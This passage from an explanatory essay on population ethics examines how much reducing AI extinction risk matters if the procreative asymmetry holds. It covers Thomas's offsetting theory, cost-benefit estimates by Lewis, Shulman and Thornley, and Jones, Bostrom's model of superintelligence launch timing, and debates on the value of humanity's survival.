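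Rival theories also have implausible implications. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that all seem hard to deny. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the proof of such a theorem, in which the conditions together generate a cycle where each world has to be better than the next. To avoid the cycle, a theory has to accept something unwelcome. This might be the repugnant conclusion, which the total view accepts, the "sadistic" conclusion that adding a few miserable people can be better than adding many people with lives barely worth living, or even the conclusion that one population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. So having some implausible implications is not enough reason to reject the asymmetry.

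### How Thomas builds a theory

A usable theory must also handle risk and mixtures of good and bad lives. According to the best-known earlier attempt, people should minimize harm. A person's harm under an option is the largest amount by which another option would have made them better off, with non-existence counted as zero. Like Roberts's variabilism, this theory counts harm only under options where the person exists, so it implies the asymmetry for the same reason.

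Suppose someone could create Eve and Cain, each with welfare 10, and Abel, with welfare –1. Creating them causes one unit of harm, to Abel, and creating nobody causes none, so the rule forbids creating them. Because any realistic future will contain some people like Abel, the rule favours extinction. Thomas thinks the good lives should be able to *offset* the bad one, making it permissible but not required to create the group, just as the good in a single life can cancel the bad without being a reason to create the person.

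He connects cases like this to choices under risk through three principles:

- *Personwise Supervenience*: if two choices give each person the same chances of the same combinations of results under the available options, treat the choices alike.
- *Statewise Supervenience*: if two choices affect the same number of people in the same ways in every possible state of the world, treat them alike, whoever those people are.
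- *Scale Invariance*: if one choice just multiplies the number of people in another, with everyone's interests in the same pattern, treat them alike.

Suppose a fair lottery decides which of the three children gets the bad life. The statewise principle implies that this makes no difference to whether one may create them. Each child now has a two-thirds chance of a good life (10) and a one-third chance of a slightly bad one (–1). The personwise principle implies that it also makes no difference if their fates are linked, so that all three do well or all three do badly. By Scale Invariance, three children with identical prospects are equivalent to one. So the group case must get the same verdict as the case of a couple whose only child would have those prospects.

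Thomas's Supervenience Theorem generalizes this reasoning. Given the three principles, a theory's verdicts about risk-free choices determine its verdicts about all choices, as do its verdicts about choices involving only one possible person. (The proof covers finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities, which hardly limits it in practice.) So anyone who accepts the principles and forbids creating a happy group because of one slightly bad life must also forbid having a child with any chance at all of a slightly bad life, which few people would accept.

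With risk out of the way, Thomas needs a rule for comparing two options, *x* and *y*. In his narrow, soft view, the strength of the reason to choose *x* over *y* is

R(x/y) = [(N_x − N_y) + (B_x − B_y)] offset by (G_x − G_y).

N is the total well-being of necessary people. Contingent people are those who exist under only one of the options. B is the total well-being of contingent people with bad lives, and G is the total for those with good lives. "Offset" means that if the last term has the opposite sign to the bracketed term, it can reduce the bracketed term to zero but can't reverse its sign. Under risk, expected totals replace the actual ones.

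For example, suppose that in *x* only Adam exists, with welfare 10, and in *y* Adam, Eve and Cain exist, with welfare 9 each. The bracket is 10 − 9 = 1 in favour of *x*. Eve's and Cain's good lives contribute 0 − 18 = −18, which more than cancels the 1, so R = 0 and either option is permissible. In the hard version, good new lives can offset only bad new lives, so R stays at 1 and one ought to choose *x*.

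The wide versions compare contingent people statistically. If one option creates a hundred new people and the other creates eighty different ones, these views treat eighty of the hundred as if they were the same people as the other eighty, and assign each person the average well-being of their group. The asymmetry applies only to the remaining twenty.

For three or more options, Thomas borrows the "beatpath" rule from voting theory, where majority preferences can also go in a circle. The rule excludes an option if a chain of required choices leads from it to another option and no equally strong chain leads back. A chain is as strong as its weakest link. In the cycle with Adam, Eve and Cain, under the narrow, hard view, the requirement to choose option 2 over 1 has strength 5, 3 over 2 has strength 30, and 1 over 3 has strength 5. The chain from 2 to 3 has strength 30, while the chain back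 through 1 has strength 5, so option 2 is excluded. The chains between 1 and 3 have strength 5 in both directions, so both options are permissible.

The same method applies to Thornley's three-option case. On the narrow, soft view, creating both people beats creating Amy alone by 9, and creating Bobby alone beats creating both by 80. No chain of comparisons leads back from a beaten option to the one that beat it, so only creating Bobby alone is permissible. Thomas's view accepts the pattern that Thornley compares to the pie order. It does not resolve the problem of the levers, because Thomas sets aside sequences of choices.

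### Extinction or a drab future

Thomas tests his four views on a choice about the long-term future. A great future contains perhaps 10^20 lives, all well worth living. A drab future contains just as many, but on average they are barely worth living. An extinct future contains none. The options are:

- **A:** Keep the status quo, which will very probably lead to a great future but has equal small chances of leading to a drab or an extinct one.
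- **B:** Rule out extinction, so that humanity gets a great future in that case too. Present people bear some cost.
- **C:** Rule out the drab future in the same way, for an equal cost.

He assumes that B and C have the same expected total well-being, and that the total view would permit either but not A. He also assumes that the drab future and the great future that would replace it contain entirely different people.

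| View | A or B? | A or C? | B or C? | Permissible if all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | C | Either | B and C |
| Narrow, hard | A | C | Either | C |
| Wide, soft | Either | C | Either | B and C |
| Wide, hard | A | C | C | C |

All four views reject the status quo and none requires removing the extinction risk. The hard views, which select C alone, appear in the 2019 working paper but not in the published article, according to the Global Priorities Institute's page for the paper. They still matter because the wide, hard view is probably the most popular type, according to a talk by Thomas.

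The narrow views reject A only on the further assumption that the drab future contains enough bad lives for their expected misery to exceed the loss to present people. The proportion of bad lives can be small. If one life in a million were bad, a drab future of 10^20 people would contain 10^14 bad lives, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that future would mean 10^11 in expectation, or about twelve for every person now alive. But if every life in the drab future were at least slightly good, the narrow, soft view would permit all three options and the narrow, hard view would require A. The wide views would still favour C over A, because they count it as an improvement when better lives replace an equal number of worse ones, even if the people are different.

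The result for the narrow, hard view also depends on how good lives offset bad ones. On Thomas's version, only the difference between the good lives in the two futures can offset bad lives. If each future's good lives could instead offset its own bad ones, they would fully offset the misery in the drab future. Only the loss to present people would then remain, and A would be required. Thomas tentatively rejects this alternative because of a case in which one option creates Eve at 5 and Cain at –1, and the other creates only Abel, at 5. Creating Eve and Cain seems wrong when the other option contains an equally good life and no bad one, but the rejected version permits it.

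Thomas thinks it would be difficult to change the example so that any of the four views required B. However, B in his example does not save anyone now alive, and even the hard views would give full weight to saving people who are.

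## How much does preventing extinction from AI matter if the asymmetry is true?

Even if the asymmetry is true, we still have the usual reasons to keep existing people alive. With eight billion people in the world, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how much it costs, which several authors have tried to estimate while giving future generations no weight.

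### What lower risk is worth to people alive today

Gregory Lewis (2018) made a rough early estimate in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would lower the risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 percent. If everyone died tomorrow, the 7.6 billion people then alive would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. One year of the project lowers that year's risk by one in a million, which saves about 250,000 years of life at roughly $4,000 per year of life. When Lewis replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200.

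That compares well with what rich countries pay for an extra year of life through healthcare, but the best global health charities can save a whole life for less than Lewis's mean price for one year. The price falls as the risk rises. If the chance of extinction this century is 10 percent, and money reduces it by the same fraction, Lewis's mean drops to about $900.

His estimate also depends on who counts. If only people alive now count, protection that starts in ten years is worth less than protection today, because some of them will have died by then. If necessary people count, meaning everyone who will exist whatever we choose, a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does harm. The choice between these views matters less for AI than for asteroids if the danger from AI comes within a few decades.

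In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war), they calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

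They consider a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, which they expect to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if only those people count.

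The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't derive from evidence about particular measures. Most of the money goes to biosecurity, however, and they put the cost of AI safety and governance at no more than $10 billion. On their conservative assumptions, that part would pay for itself by lowering the chance of catastrophe by only about one in 50,000, which is far less than 0.1 percentage points.

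Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that much larger sums are worth spending on AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. When Jones varied the assumptions, spending at least 1 percent of GDP was worthwhile in most cases. The exceptions mainly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

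All three estimates depend on a guess about how much safety a given amount of money buys, because nobody knows. But they do show that the asymmetry is a weak reason for spending almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. It would mainly leave out measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges to help civilization recover. They think governments should fund those measures only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.

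### Why AI is unlike an asteroid

Deflecting an asteroid costs only money, but delaying AI could also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might save people who would otherwise die of disease and old age. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these lives against the risk of extinction, counting only people who are alive now, which is a change from his perspective in *Astronomical Waste*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will eventually die too.

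Suppose that without superintelligence people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would end ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching when

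(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. Radical life extension does most of the work here. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

The threshold also falls if people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years on Bostrom's assumptions, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the threshold from 97 to 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 72 percent.

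But launching later is usually also an option, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances, while people keep dying at 2.5 percent a year, the constant rate that matches a life expectancy of 40 years. Waiting another year is then worthwhile roughly as long as the research lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived an immediate launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away, when the risk is about 19 percent.

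For that rate of progress, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following best delays:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
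| The same, with risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries people could gain, while a better life after launch shortens the wait. Risk aversion, which Bostrom models by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before, lengthens it because people become less willing to risk the years they already have. Even with risk aversion, a risk that starts at 50 or 80 percent is still about 21 percent at the best launch date. A short delay is enough if research lowers the risk very quickly, and there is often little point in waiting if research hardly lowers it at all.

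The constant death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. At 2.5 percent a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. At that rate, if all years count equally, it would be worth waiting until the risk was about 6 percent instead of 19. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the correction shrinks over time, but it is large for the first few years.

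Bostrom favors building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects researchers to learn much more about safety once they can test the actual system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, the system arrives in five years, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Once it arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for nearly four months, then 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent.

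Bostrom worries that a longer or badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become permanent. But much of the case for building the system quickly depends on an assumed burst of safety progress. A breakthrough against ageing that did not need superintelligence would also justify a longer wait, as he agrees, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

### Should people accept the gamble?

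In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and relies on a calculation about their well-being instead of what they want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

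Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion that followed, he added that the person-affecting perspective may be part of the truth, but he doesn't think it is the whole truth. He also pointed out that someone can work out what would be good for a patient and still leave the decision to the patient. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery analogy leaves out the hardest part of the consent question. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't prevent anyone else from having it, whereas a single launch would decide the matter for everyone.

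Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so judged by life expectancy, this launch is as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would find the launch appalling. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the 3 percent who survive the launch could have descendants.

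Bostrom replied that the 97 percent threshold shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that the deal leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to egalitarians. These distinctions are fair, but they also show that the threshold is little help in deciding whether to launch. A person-affecting view is about whose interests matter, and someone can hold one without adding up everyone's expected years and accepting any gamble that raises the total.

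Counting life-years also leaves out much of what existing people care about, such as their children's future and the survival of humanity. Bostrom thinks family ties may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might accept an earlier launch for their grandparents'. He leaves people's wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis.

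That wish could make a large difference. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best launch date is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting about another thirteen years would halve the risk to 16 percent and reduce people's life expectancy by only a tenth, from about 770 years to 700. Many people would surely give up a tenth of such a long life to halve the chance of human extinction.

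Bostrom's perspective is also narrower than the asymmetry, because it leaves out the misery of people who don't exist yet. A launch could go badly without killing anyone, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept billions of people in servitude for generations. Bostrom's model contains no outcome worse than death, and he sets aside digital minds that might matter morally. Even a small chance that a launch would lead to vast numbers of suffering minds might outweigh everything existing people stand to gain.

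Counting future misery can also weigh against caution. Superintelligence might relieve suffering that would otherwise continue for centuries, and extinction would prevent all later human misery.

### Does it matter whether humanity survives?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process can be bad. If a superintelligence killed everyone violently, that would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims. If it gave people good arguments for not having children, and everyone freely stopped, nothing bad would have happened. A sudden, painless end would be bad only if death can harm the person who dies.

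Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still wants strong measures against extinction. The last people might suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that everyone they loved and everything they had worked for was ending. But on this view, the difference between a disaster that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone is another 80 million deaths, which would be terrible but no worse than 80 million deaths in any other disaster.

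Even if the asymmetry is true, being extinct could be bad for reasons other than the loss of future happiness. Frick discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that many activities would lose their point if nobody came after us. Cancer researchers and social reformers work partly for later generations, and traditions last only if someone carries them on. Frick agrees but thinks this concern fades after a few generations, so it can't explain why people should prepare for an asteroid that might arrive in thousands of years. That limit matters less for AI if the danger is only decades away. But a catastrophe that soon would also kill the people whose projects it ended, so Scheffler's reason would add to a loss that was already enormous.

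James Lenman denies that the timing of human extinction matters in itself, given that humanity will die out one day anyway. He finds it hard to see why, if white rhinos already exist, having more of them alive at one time would be better for its own sake. He then asks why it should be better to have more of them over time, by the species lasting longer. He draws the same conclusion about humanity. Some philosophers reply that early extinction would cut the human story short, like the death of a child. Lenman answers that the history of a species, unlike a human life, has no natural shape, so "humanity's childhood" just means whatever comes early. Frick finds this answer convincing.

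Frick replies to Lenman that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for the happiness it contains. This could explain why it matters that humanity lasts longer, even if having more people at once does not. In a passage that Torres quotes, Scheffler connects valuing something with wanting it to last. Someone who values an old language, for example, wants people to go on speaking it but need not want twice as many speakers. Lenman could still ask why the language should last another thousand years when it will disappear eventually. Frick's account is therefore most persuasive to people who already think valuable things are worth preserving, but that attitude is common and doesn't assume that adding happy lives is good.

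AI also raises the question of what has this value. Some longtermists use "humanity" to include any descendants with a comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. On this definition, as Torres points out, a superintelligence could kill every member of our species without causing "human extinction". An AI that could reason morally, make art and understand the universe might preserve much of humanity's value if that value comes from those abilities, but not if it belongs to our own species and its way of life. In either case, the killing would wrong the eight billion people who died.

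Final value also has no specified size. It need not grow with the number of future people, so it doesn't support the enormous sacrifices that the total view seems to require for the sake of 10^20 possible lives. But it could easily be strong enough to justify the thirteen-year wait in Bostrom's model, where halving the risk means giving up a tenth of a very long life.
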